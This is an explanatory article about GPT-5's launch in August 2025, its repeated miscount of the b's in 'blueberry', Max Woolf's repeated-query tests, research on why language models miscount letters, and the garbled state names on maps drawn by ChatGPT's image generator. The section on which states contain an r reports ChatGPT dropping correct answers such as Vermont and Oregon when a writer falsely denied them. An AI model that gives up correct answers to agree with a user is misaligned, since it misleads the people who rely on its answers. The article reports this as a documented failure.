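# GPT-5's miscount of the letter b in "blueberry", August 2025

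## GPT-5's launch and the blueberry exchange

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT, and compared using it to talking with an expert with a doctorate. Within hours, people were posting conversations on the social network Bluesky in which ChatGPT gave the number of b's in "blueberry" as three instead of two. In the most widely shared conversation, which the sociologist Kieran Healy posted, ChatGPT kept answering three despite several rounds of objections.

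Soon after learning to read, most children can count how many times a letter appears in a word. Language models had been getting this wrong for at least a year before GPT-5, and many users knew it, so the question about "blueberry" was partly a trap. It drew attention in August 2025 because of what OpenAI had said earlier the same day.

### What OpenAI said on 7 August

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream that began at 10am Pacific time and, according to *GPT-5 Review* (Furze, 2025), ran for over an hour. In the livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-3 had been something like a high school student, with flashes of brilliance and a lot of annoyance, and that GPT-4 was maybe like a college student. With GPT-5, he said, people would be talking to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" (Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). He also called GPT-5 the most reliable reasoning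 model OpenAI had shipped (Keegan, 2025, *GPT-5*, in Sherwood News).

Altman made a similar but slightly softer claim to journalists. The Journal's *OpenAI releases new ChatGPT version with 'PhD level' expertise* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic". This describes an impression, but in the same remarks he described GPT-3 in terms of accuracy, saying that a question to it might bring a right answer or "something crazy". A reader could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 no longer gave crazy answers. Altman did mention one limit, which was that GPT-5 does not keep learning from new things it encounters once it is in use. He thought that artificial general intelligence, the kind that thinks the way people do, should do so.

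The PhD comparison is much less prominent in OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), where it appears in a passage on tone. OpenAI had cut back the flattery and unnecessary emojis of GPT-4o, the default model that GPT-5 replaced, and wrote that using GPT-5 should feel more like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", which on its own mostly describes the model's manner.

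Press coverage merged the different wordings into a single PhD-level claim. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), for example, reported that Altman had promised even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence. Free users did get access to GPT-5, but only up to a usage limit, after which a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, took over. OpenAI told journalists that nearly 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and that all of them would get GPT-5 at no charge.

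OpenAI backed its claims with test scores, including GPT-5's 94.6% without tools on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students. OpenAI noted that it had run the models at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the quick replies that ChatGPT gave to most questions.

### Several models behind one name

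GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models. Many users thought it was a single model, according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. A fast model without reasoning answered most questions. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, handled harder ones. Software called a router decided which of the two would handle each message.

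OpenAI said the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it required tools, and any explicit instruction from the user. For example, a user could get the reasoning model by typing "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on measured correctness and user behavior, including when users switched models manually. After a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining questions.

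Before GPT-5, users picked a model from a long menu, which Altman described to the press as a "very confusing mess". Paying users could still choose GPT-5 Thinking themselves, but for everyone else the choice was now largely automatic.

Two people could type the same question on the same evening and get answers from different models, and a screenshot of the reply does not always show which model wrote it. The router probably sent most of these questions to the fast model, since a short spelling question looks easy. Some free users may have had only the fast model, because OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach them. Altman also said afterwards that the router had not been working properly at launch.

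When The Journal typed "Is this ChatGPT-5?", the chatbot replied that the conversation was with GPT-4o. This might have been a false answer from GPT-5, or a true one from GPT-4o if the account did not yet have the new model. Language models cannot reliably check their own version, so the reply is weak evidence of which model was in use.

The names change again in the API, the interface programmers use to query a named model without the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published the same day, explains that "gpt-5" in the API is the reasoning model. The fast model from ChatGPT is called gpt-5-chat-latest there, usually shortened to GPT-5 Chat. The post also notes that setting the API's gpt-5 to minimal reasoning does not produce GPT-5 Chat, which is a different model. A programmer who queried gpt-5 and got the right number of b's had therefore not repeated what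 most ChatGPT users did.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's models developed, argues that the public presentation of GPT-5 deliberately makes the definition of "model" unclear. OpenAI said it presented GPT-5 this way for simplicity and planned to combine the parts into one model in the near future. Whatever the intention, a claim that GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry" is incomplete unless it specifies which GPT-5 model answered.

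### Tokens and the strawberry test

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model works on these numbers rather than on individual letters. Mark Johnson, a reader of the linguistics blog Language Log, explained in a comment on its post *AI systems still can't count* (2025) that there are usually more than 100,000 different tokens and that the number for each is arbitrary.

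Take "strawberry". The tokenizer for GPT-4o split it into three tokens:

  - st, which contains no r;
  - raw, which contains one;
  - berry, which contains two.

A person looking at the letters counts three r's, but GPT-4o received three numbers, and nothing in the third number shows that it stands for five letters or that two of them are r's. To count correctly, a model must have learned the spelling of each token from its training text, and it must then add up the r's across tokens. Johnson thought it amazing that models can spell at all under these conditions, though they often spell words correctly.

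"How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard demonstration of the problem during 2024. ChatGPT often answered two. By 19 June, users were discussing the error on OpenAI's developer forum in a thread titled *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"* (2024), where one user reproduced it and reported that adding a single line fixed it. The linguistics blog Language Log took up the question in August in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). A commenter there had tried the question and got the correct number, so the error was intermittent even when it was best known.

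A coincidence of names helped keep the question in circulation. OpenAI had code-named its first reasoning model, o1, "Strawberry", and some people assumed the name referred to the test. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, denied this and wrote that the team had just chosen a random word. The programmer Simon Willison reposted Brown's remark on his blog.

Users were still testing ChatGPT's letter counting long after GPT-5's launch. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that "at long last" the chatbot could count the r's in strawberry. Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one posted an answer in which the chatbot counted only one. TechRadar (2026) tried a later model, GPT-5.5, which counted correctly for strawberry but found only two r's in cranberry. A correct answer to such a well-known question is weak evidence that a model can count letters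 in other words.

Changing the fruit was therefore an obvious thing to try in August 2025, though not entirely new. By early 2024, a Reddit user had already asked why ChatGPT did not know whether "blueberry" has an r in it.

### The conversation about blueberry

The word "blueberry" is spelled b-l-u-e-b-e-r-r-y. It has nine letters, and only the first and fifth are b's.

Michael Paulauski, a Bluesky user, asked GPT-5 through the ChatGPT app how many b's there are in blueberry, and it answered three. Healy then posted on Bluesky, "I had to try the 'blueberry' thing myself with GPT5", and added that he merely reported the results. His phrasing suggests that the miscount was already circulating. Keegan's article shows the post with a time of 8:04pm on 7 August, while The Journal, in Ireland, shows it at 1:04am on 8 August. The first time is therefore US Eastern, and Healy posted about seven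 hours after the livestream began.

Healy asked ChatGPT "How many times does the letter b appear in blueberry", with no special instructions. On his blog, he arranged the screenshots in three stages and captioned them like an academic argument. In the first, ChatGPT answered three. In the second and longest, Healy objected and the chatbot explained, defended and elaborated on its count. The last is a friendlier chat in which he tried once more to rebut it. He wrote the word in different forms during the exchange, including one with spaces between the letters, and ChatGPT counted three every time. The spaced version bears on the cause of the error because it breaks the word into single letters before the model receives it.

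*ChatGP-5 Really Insists That There Are Three B's in the Word Blueberry* (2025), an article from the entertainment site Distractify, includes some of the replies. In one, the chatbot placed the b's at positions 1, 5 and 7. The first two are right, but position 7 is an r. Other replies referred to a "double-b moment" in the middle of the word, and one added that it "makes the word feel extra bouncy". The only doubled letter in blueberry is the r, at positions 7 and 8. The two explanations also conflict, since b's at positions 5 and 7 would have an e between them. According to the article, ChatGPT was spelling the word correctly, with two b's, while making these claims.

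The tone of GPT-5's replies probably helped spread the post as much as the miscount did. Healy singled out "Yep", "Nope", "Exactly" and an offer to "slow it down" for him. He wrote that, in fairness to GPT-5, he had met people with PhDs who were just as committed to their own particular blueberry, and he conceded at the end that the chatbot had the makings of a fine philosopher.

Other users also got the miscount, but not always with the persistence that made Healy's exchange famous. Peter Thal Larsen, also on Bluesky, had a similar conversation in which ChatGPT kept answering three. Another user got three at first, but after the user said the answer was two, ChatGPT immediately corrected itself and placed both b's correctly. It answered two when the user repeated the original question in the same conversation.

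Distractify's writer tried the question the day after the launch, got the correct answer, and suggested that the problem had already been fixed. One correct reply was weak evidence of that. A different model could have handled the question, and chatbots like ChatGPT choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question differently.

In an update to his blog post, Healy wrote that his student Andrés had tried the question and got the correct answer, two. He joked that this was a point for replicability. In the same update he responded to readers who had suggested rewording his prompt. He accepted that they meant well but was not especially impressed by the idea that he should spend time engineering a prompt to get the right answer to such a simple question. In later updates he wrote about how companies sell such tools.

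## Repeated tests and why language models miscount letters

People are more likely to post a screenshot of a funny failure than of a correct answer, so screenshots are a poor guide to how often GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry". It is better to ask the same question many times and record every reply. The data scientist Max Woolf did this with ten models and published the results in *Can modern LLMs actually count the number of b's in "blueberry"?* on 12 August 2025, five days after GPT-5's launch.

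### Woolf's experiment

Five of the ten models came from OpenAI: GPT-5 Chat, the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. The others were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The ten included both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Woolf left out the full-size reasoning model, named gpt-5 in OpenAI's API, so his results provide little evidence about GPT-5 Thinking.

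Woolf sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one API. Each request contained only the question, in Healy's wording. He left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, at its default. He wanted replies close to what an ordinary user would get.

Woolf collected about 3,700 replies and used a second language model to extract the number from each. A simple text search would have missed answers such as "once", or picked the wrong number from a reply that contained several. The second model made errors on about 0.5% of the replies, which Woolf corrected.

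He began by asking each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry". He suspected that companies had trained their models on this famous question, so he treated it as a baseline. Nine of the ten models answered correctly every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two and sometimes four.

Woolf then asked each model 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most got a perfect score again. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a model that makes no mistakes in 274 attempts probably has an error rate below about 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b made some mistakes, but GPT-5 Chat was wrong so often that Woolf checked whether his own code was at fault. The raw replies confirmed the result. He also queried gpt-5-chat-latest through OpenAI's API instead of OpenRouter, and consistently got poor results.

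In one wrong reply that Woolf found, GPT-5 Chat put only the two real b's in bold, then listed "b, b, b" and gave the total as three, followed by a tick. In another, it misspelled the word as "blueberrby", which added a third b.

Many of GPT-5 Chat's correct replies also began with the wrong number. One first gave the count as three, listed the first and fifth letters as b's, then highlighted an r and added "wait, no b here". It then spelled out the word, numbered the b's and ended with a count of two. Woolf marked such replies as correct, so his score for GPT-5 Chat is, if anything, too high.

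The order of the steps probably matters, because a language model writes its reply one token at a time and each new token depends on the text so far. In these examples GPT-5 Chat gave a total before writing out any letters, and the wrong total then became part of the text it was continuing. In the reply that Woolf reproduced, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the word as separate letters and then checked all nine positions before giving the total.

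Reasoning models have room to do this before they answer, but they do not always use it. In one of its failures, gpt-oss-20b wrote "Likely answer: 1" in its reasoning and never spelled the word. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning listed three b's, "the first and the two in the middle". ChatGPT, which is made by a different company, had described the same nonexistent double b to Healy.

### The broken router and signs of a fix

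In a statement on 8 August, reposted by Willison (2025), Altman attributed GPT-5's poor first day to a fault in the router, which he called the autoswitcher. It had broken the day before and was out of action "for a chunk of the day", he wrote, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Axios reported that some queries had not reached the reasoning model as they should have, and judged the model without reasoning to be much less of an advance.

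The timing is plausible, since Healy posted his conversation on the evening of 7 August. But Altman did not give the hours of the failure, and even a working router might have chosen the fast model.

Woolf concluded that the router was not to blame. His requests named GPT-5 Chat directly, so no router was involved, and he got the same kind of strange replies days after Altman said the problem was over. His conclusion seems right for the miscount itself, since a broken router cannot explain why the fast model answered three. A faulty router could explain why ChatGPT users got that model, so routing may still have affected how many people saw the miscount.

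There is some evidence that ChatGPT improved quickly. Gary Marcus wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025) that he had used GPT-5 for about an hour and that initial problems with counting "r's in blueberries" had already been corrected. He may have meant b's. Marcus has long criticized language models and was scathing about GPT-5 in the same article, so he had little reason to be generous.

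Marcus's experience is compatible with Woolf's results. Altman had also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the point at which it passes a question to the reasoning model. If ChatGPT now sent more spelling questions to GPT-5 Thinking, users would see correct answers even if GPT-5 Chat had not improved. OpenAI could also have changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model at the start of each conversation, which a plain API request does not include. Or Marcus may have been lucky; his article does not say how many times he asked.

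On launch day, a few users got ChatGPT to concede by telling it the right answer. This is even weaker evidence, because the model can repeat the "two" in the user's message without counting. The correction doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

### Do tokens make the task impossible?

According to Woolf, a surprising number of commenters dismissed the errors when Healy's post became popular on the programming forum Hacker News. They argued that language models receive tokens instead of letters and therefore fundamentally cannot count letters. Woolf replied that a fundamental limit should affect every language model. All ten models he tested work on tokens, and most counted the b's correctly every time.

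The weaker defence that tokens make letter counting harder is more reasonable. But GPT-5 Chat had evidently learned to spell "blueberry", since it spelled it correctly in the replies where it changed its answer to two.

GPT-5 also counted three b's when the word was spaced out in Healy's conversation, which is a further difficulty for the defence. Spacing is an old workaround that makes each letter its own token. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, the programmer legoktm (2024) found that ChatGPT counted the three r's in "s t r a w b e r r y" correctly, but said he had had mixed success with the method before.

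Defenders of GPT-5 answered, correctly, that spaced letters are tokens too. But the usual argument is that models miscount because they can't see the individual letters in a token such as "berry", and this doesn't apply to a token that stands for a single b. To count the b's in the spaced word, the model only has to count how often b occurs in a short list. If it fails, the problem is with counting or with something else in the conversation.

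When Healy tried the spaced version, ChatGPT had already answered three and defended it, and those replies were part of the text it was continuing. They may have made another "three" more likely regardless of the spacing. A cleaner test would put the spaced word in a new conversation and repeat the trial many times.

Researchers had studied the role of tokens before GPT-5. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues gave 10,000 randomly chosen words to eight models from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. They asked how many times each letter appeared in each word and marked the word wrong if any count was off. The best model, GPT-4o, got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong. This task is stricter than Healy's question about one letter, so the 17% is not directly comparable with Woolf's results.

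The researchers then looked at which words caused errors. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors, GPT-4o | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
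| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last feature measures repetition. "Blueberry" has nine letters but only six different ones, because b, e and r each occur twice, so it scores three. Every model made more errors on words with more repetition, while the number of tokens mattered much less.

Fu and colleagues also found similar error rates for letters that occur twice within one token and letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, which suggests that they could identify letters but had trouble adding them up. The researchers concluded that tokenization was not the main problem.

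That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The number of tokens in a word is a crude measure of how well a model has learned the word's spelling, and a single-token word can still be hard. The study also did not compare the same words with and without spaces between the letters, which would be the most direct test. Its results still make it difficult to attribute the miscounts to tokens alone.

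### What happens inside smaller models

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have worked out the count, or it may have worked it out and then failed to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which happens. They studied twelve small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

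The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score about 33%. The base models scored about the same, and the versions trained to follow instructions mostly reached around 40%. Some models hardly seemed to be counting. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered "1" for almost every word.

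To look for the count inside the models, the researchers used a technique called probing. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read one fact from such a list. If **h** is the list, the probe calculates

**z** = W**h**

where W is a table of weights that the probe learns from examples, and **z** contains one score for each possible count. The count with the highest score is the probe's answer. The researchers tested each probe on words that were not among its training examples, so it could not succeed by memorizing them.

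At the last token of the word, the probes got the count right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to give the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information had been lost by then.

The researchers then converted the numbers at each stage into a provisional answer, as if the model had stopped there. In the last layers, probability shifted from the correct count to the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-3B, three components in the final two layers moved about 4%, 9% and 8% of the probability away from the correct answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5%, came from one component in the final layer. Datta and colleagues describe this as suppression of the correct answer.

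The size of the effect varied a lot between examples, and a successful probe does not prove that the model could have used the information the probe found. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out the letters, much as GPT-5 Chat did in the first line of its replies. Most models in Woolf's test had an easier task because they could spell the word first. The largest model did no better than the smallest, but at 9 billion parameters it was too small to show whether the same is true of the largest commercial models.

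Similar errors occur when models count whole tokens instead of the letters within them. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list in which "apple", a single token, appeared ten times and asked for the number of apples. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, although probes could read the correct count from both models' internal representations almost perfectly. Particular components late in the network replaced the correct count with the wrong number, and disabling the main one changed the answer.

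Venkatesh also found that putting commas between the words fixed the count in two of the three models that had failed. Giving a model one token per item, as the spaced version of "blueberry" does, therefore does not guarantee a correct count, and a small change in format can determine whether the model counts correctly.

Larger models make comparable mistakes with lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. Random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as common words, but every model counted the random strings more accurately. The strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. When the models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time.

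The seven models failed in different ways. Some often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1-70B usually undercounted. Adjusting one late component corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in a Gemma model that made the same kind of mistake. GPT-5 Chat may therefore have miscounted for a different reason from the one Datta and colleagues found in much smaller models.

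These studies did not examine GPT-5. Probing requires access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI's API does not provide. The studies make it plausible that GPT-5 Chat encoded the correct count internally but did not use it in its answer, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly.

### Did "strawberry" teach the answer three?

None of this explains why GPT-5 Chat was perfect on "strawberry" but poor on "blueberry", or why it tended to answer "three". Woolf suggested that "blueberry" was different enough from the familiar question to cause trouble. Training on "strawberry" may also have taught GPT-5 Chat to answer "three" when someone asks about letters in the name of a berry, but this is a guess, as OpenAI has not published the training data.

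The direction of the error gives some support to the idea that the model tends to answer three for berries. When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the mistakes that Fu and colleagues recorded were too low, whereas GPT-5 Chat's was too high, so something specific to the question may have pushed the number up. However, the later GPT-5.5 counted only two r's in "cranberry" when TechRadar tried it, although three would have been correct.

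Outsiders could test the idea by asking GPT-5 Chat to count the b's in matched words, hundreds of times each and always in a new conversation. "Bluebells" would be a good comparison because, like "blueberry", it has nine letters, with b's in first and fifth place and a double letter in seventh and eighth. If the model counted two b's in "bluebells" but three in "blueberry" and "blackberry", the word "berry" would be the likely cause. If it also counted three in "bluebells", the strawberry explanation would look much weaker.

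Misspelled words can also help detect memorized answers. Artificial Analysis' *Strawrbrerrry [sic] eval* tests whether models can count the r's in "strawrbrerrry", which has six. A model that answered three would probably be repeating the answer it had learned for "strawberry".

Even a clear pattern in these answers would not prove that training on "strawberry" caused it. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an open model on the strawberry question and another on an unrelated question, then compare how often each miscounts the b's in "blueberry" as three.

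## The maps with invented state names

Two other errors circulated alongside the blueberry miscount. ChatGPT wrote that states such as Texas have the letter r in their names, and it produced maps of the United States that labelled Oregon "Onegon". News coverage tended to conflate the two errors, but the maps came from a different model than the text did.

A Bluesky user called radams ran into both problems in one conversation on the evening of 7 August. GPT-5 included Indiana, Illinois and Texas in its list of states with an r, then offered to show the states on a highlighted map, and the user accepted. None of those three names contains an r, so the list is a failure of spelling, although Keegan, whose article includes the post, described it as a "classic failure of being bad at maps".

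### Which states contain an r?

The correct number of U.S. states with an R in their names is 21: Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Maryland, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia.

The longest published test is in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*. ChatGPT gave the right total, 21, but its list wrongly included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. It cannot have produced both the total and the list by checking each name. It may have learned the total from text about the same puzzle, or its mistakes may have cancelled out.

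The writer then challenged some of the states, sometimes correctly and sometimes as a bluff. ChatGPT admitted that Minnesota was a mistake and lowered the total to 20, but this made the total wrong because it did not look for the states it had missed. When asked why Vermont was on the list, ChatGPT replied that Vermont does have an r, but it gave way when the writer denied this. It also gave way over Oregon. The total was now 18, so ChatGPT had apparently subtracted one for each state it gave up.

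ChatGPT never agreed that Alaska has an r, however hard the writer pushed, so its other concessions are hard to explain as a simple habit of agreeing with the user. It may have got Alaska right because it spelled out "A l a s k a" in its reply, whereas for Oregon it mentioned checking "letter by letter" but wrote no letters. The replies Woolf got from GPT-5 Chat also tended to be correct once the model had spelled the word. The conversation ended when the writer reached the free usage limit, shortly after ChatGPT added, unprompted, that Washington and Wisconsin belonged on the list.

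Models from other companies did no better. xAI's Grok answered 24. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 34, then listed 22 states, correctly except for Wyoming. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40. The question is harder than the one about "blueberry" because it requires 50 separate judgements. A model that got each state right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect list about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

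### Onegon and President Brusen

On 8 August, the technology site The Register asked GPT-5 to "generate a map of the USA with each state named", a prompt that a Bluesky user had posted the day before. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025) quotes the results at length. The states had the right shapes and sizes, but only Montana and Kansas had the right names. Oklahoma was labelled "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia", and some of the letters were illegible.

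A map of South America came out better, according to Briefly's *GPT-5 makes up presidents, states when asked to draw*, a summary of the same article. The largest countries were named correctly, but Ecuador was labeled "Felizio" and Uruguay "Urigim".

The Register also asked for a timeline of the US presidency naming every president. By then 45 people had held the office, but the picture showed only 26. It put Thomas Jefferson, the third president, in 1931 and misspelled his name. It listed the fourth president as "Willian H. Brusen" and put him in the White House in 1991.

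Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, repeated both requests the next morning. His map had more correct names than The Register's, though North Dakota was labeled "MOROTA" and South Carolina "SOLTH CARRUNA". He then asked GPT-5 for a written list of the states with their capitals and their areas in square miles, and the list was perfect.

GPT-5 did worse with a timeline of presidents. The first picture had no years, and the next-to-last president was "EDWARD WIERDL". GPT-5 wrote that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to try again. In the second version, the most recent president was "TRUMPP JOE". Liberman ran out of time after the eighth version.

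The written list is good evidence that GPT-5 could spell the names of the states. It does not show whether GPT-5 knew where they are, but "MOROTA" is clearly a spelling error, not a geographical one. The errors arose somewhere in the process of turning the text into a picture. The repeated attempts at the presidents also suggest that the system could describe the fault much more easily than it could correct it.

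### How ChatGPT made pictures

OpenAI's documents indicate that GPT-5 did not draw the maps. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, a reference page for programmers, lists text and images as the model's inputs but only text as its output. It lists image generation separately, as a tool the model can use. OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 reasoning model also marks images as "input only".

The pictures almost certainly came from the image generator that OpenAI had built into the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced it on 25 March as the new default in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not replace it until 16 December, according to *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025). Programmers could use the same generator through the API under the name gpt-image-1, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases gpt-image-1 Model via API for Developer Integration* (2025) reported. In the API, the chat model rewrites the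 user's request and passes it to the image model, according to OpenAI's programming guide *Image generation*. ChatGPT probably worked in a similar way.

Earlier generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E were diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. OpenAI (2025) described the GPT-4o generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

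Diffusion may still have played a part at the end. For one example picture in the March announcement, OpenAI's prompt described a whiteboard with the words "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". A transformer is the type of network that most language models use. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, similarly guessed that the model first lays out the picture in patches from top left to bottom right, and that a diffusion model then turns this rough version into the finished image.

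A system can spell a name correctly in text and still misspell it in an image, partly because it produces the letters differently. To write "Oregon" in a reply, GPT-5 only has to choose the right token or tokens, and the correct letters come with them. This makes familiar words easy to spell, although tokens may also make their letters harder to count. An image generator has to form each letter out of pixels, and a small change in a stroke can turn one letter into another, such as the r in "Oregon" into the n in "Onegon".

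Training may correct such slips only weakly. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who runs Lesan AI, pointed out in 2024 that writing takes up a very small part of most images, so diffusion models learn the patterns that cover more pixels. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* quotes this explanation. It applies to the GPT-4o generator only if diffusion produced the final image.

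The number of labels was probably a problem too. OpenAI had said that the generator could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, compared with about 5 to 8 for other systems. A label is not quite the same as an object, but a map with 50 labels, many in very small type, is well beyond that range.

### Was GPT-5 to blame?

Defenders of GPT-5 argued that the pictures were no evidence against it because an older model had drawn them. An earlier example supports them. On 5 August, two days before GPT-5's release, Pepinsky (2025), in *Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, described asking ChatGPT for a map of the region's language families. More explicit instructions did not fix the map, and he called its legend "bananas".

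In his article on the launch, Marcus mentioned the defence that the pictures came from an older image model. He did not find it compelling, because people expected GPT-5 to be close to artificial general intelligence and "fully multimodal", meaning able to work with pictures as well as text. He was writing about pictures of objects and their parts, but the same reply applies to the maps.

The defence is right about what GPT-5 knew. Liberman's written list shows that the model knew Oregon's name, so Quartz was wrong to describe it as a model that "thinks Oregon is called 'Onegon'". The maps are therefore poor evidence against the claim that GPT-5 had expert knowledge.

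Marcus has the better case about ChatGPT as a product. A user who asked for a map had no reason to know that a second model would draw it. GPT-5 also contributed to the error, since it passed the request on when it could have written a list or warned that the labels might be wrong.

GPT-5 could describe the problem when someone complained. In Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025), Liberman objected to a picture of books by "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison". GPT-5 replied that the image generator often invents text on book spines, and recommended adding real lettering afterwards. Liberman accepted the suggestion. The next picture had a book by "SMAKESPEARE", and the one after that was correct.

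In March, OpenAI had also written that the generator "excels at accurately rendering text" and could draw on GPT-4o's knowledge, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) referred to "reliably incorporating text into images". The August maps contradict these statements much more directly than they contradict anything OpenAI said about GPT-5's expertise. OpenAI disclosed that many of its March examples were selected. The whiteboard picture was the best of eight, whereas Liberman's eight timelines of the presidents were consecutive attempts.

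### Labelled pictures since August 2025

An image label can be garbled or correctly written but in the wrong place. Misplaced labels were already common in 2025. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) reproduces a picture the economist Gary Smith had requested of a possum with five body parts labelled. The possum looked reasonable, but the line for the nose led to a leg and the line for the tail led to a foot. ChatGPT did better when Liberman uploaded an existing picture for it to label, though this was a single trial, and one reader pointed out that the label for a hand was on an empty spot.

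Newer versions of the chatbot did not necessarily produce better pictures. On 15 December 2025, the financial strategist Peter Berezin posted an animal alphabet that ChatGPT had made with GPT-5.1. It had 25 letters, and K was for "Lion". Wilkins (2025), in *When Asked to Generate an Alphabet Poster for Preschoolers*, tried the newer GPT-5.2 and got 24 letters. Berezin posted his alphabet a day before OpenAI replaced the March image generator, so GPT-5.1 was still using the generator that had drawn the August maps. OpenAI claimed that the replacement, GPT Image 1.5, handled small and dense text better, but conceded that its results were still imperfect.

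In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often image models make such errors. They asked ten models to make 600 infographics from supplied data, then used a language model to check each picture against about nine yes/no questions. Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its infographics were correct throughout. For GPT Image 1.5, the figures were 55% and 12%. One of the hardest checks was whether all the required data appeared, and the 26-president timeline also failed in this way.

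OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026. The company claimed the model could produce accurate charts and scientific diagrams, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new thinking mode that let the system reason and search the web before drawing. The model reportedly passed at least one map test, on the Aztec, Maya and Inca empires, which Index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* describes as a first for an OpenAI model. But OpenAI cautioned that diagram labels, especially those with precise arrows, might still need checking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*.

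Three months later, on 26 July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa with errors that nobody had caught, in a presentation at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The map named six countries: Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon. Hansler (2026) reported for CNN, in *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries*, that none of the lines led from a name to the right country. The map put Nigeria in the Sahara, with no coast, and Mozambique in the Horn of Africa.

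Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) found a watermark in the map image indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said it was investigating. The watermark does not show which image model generated the map or what the prompt was. The State Department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had changed the slides in a hurry.

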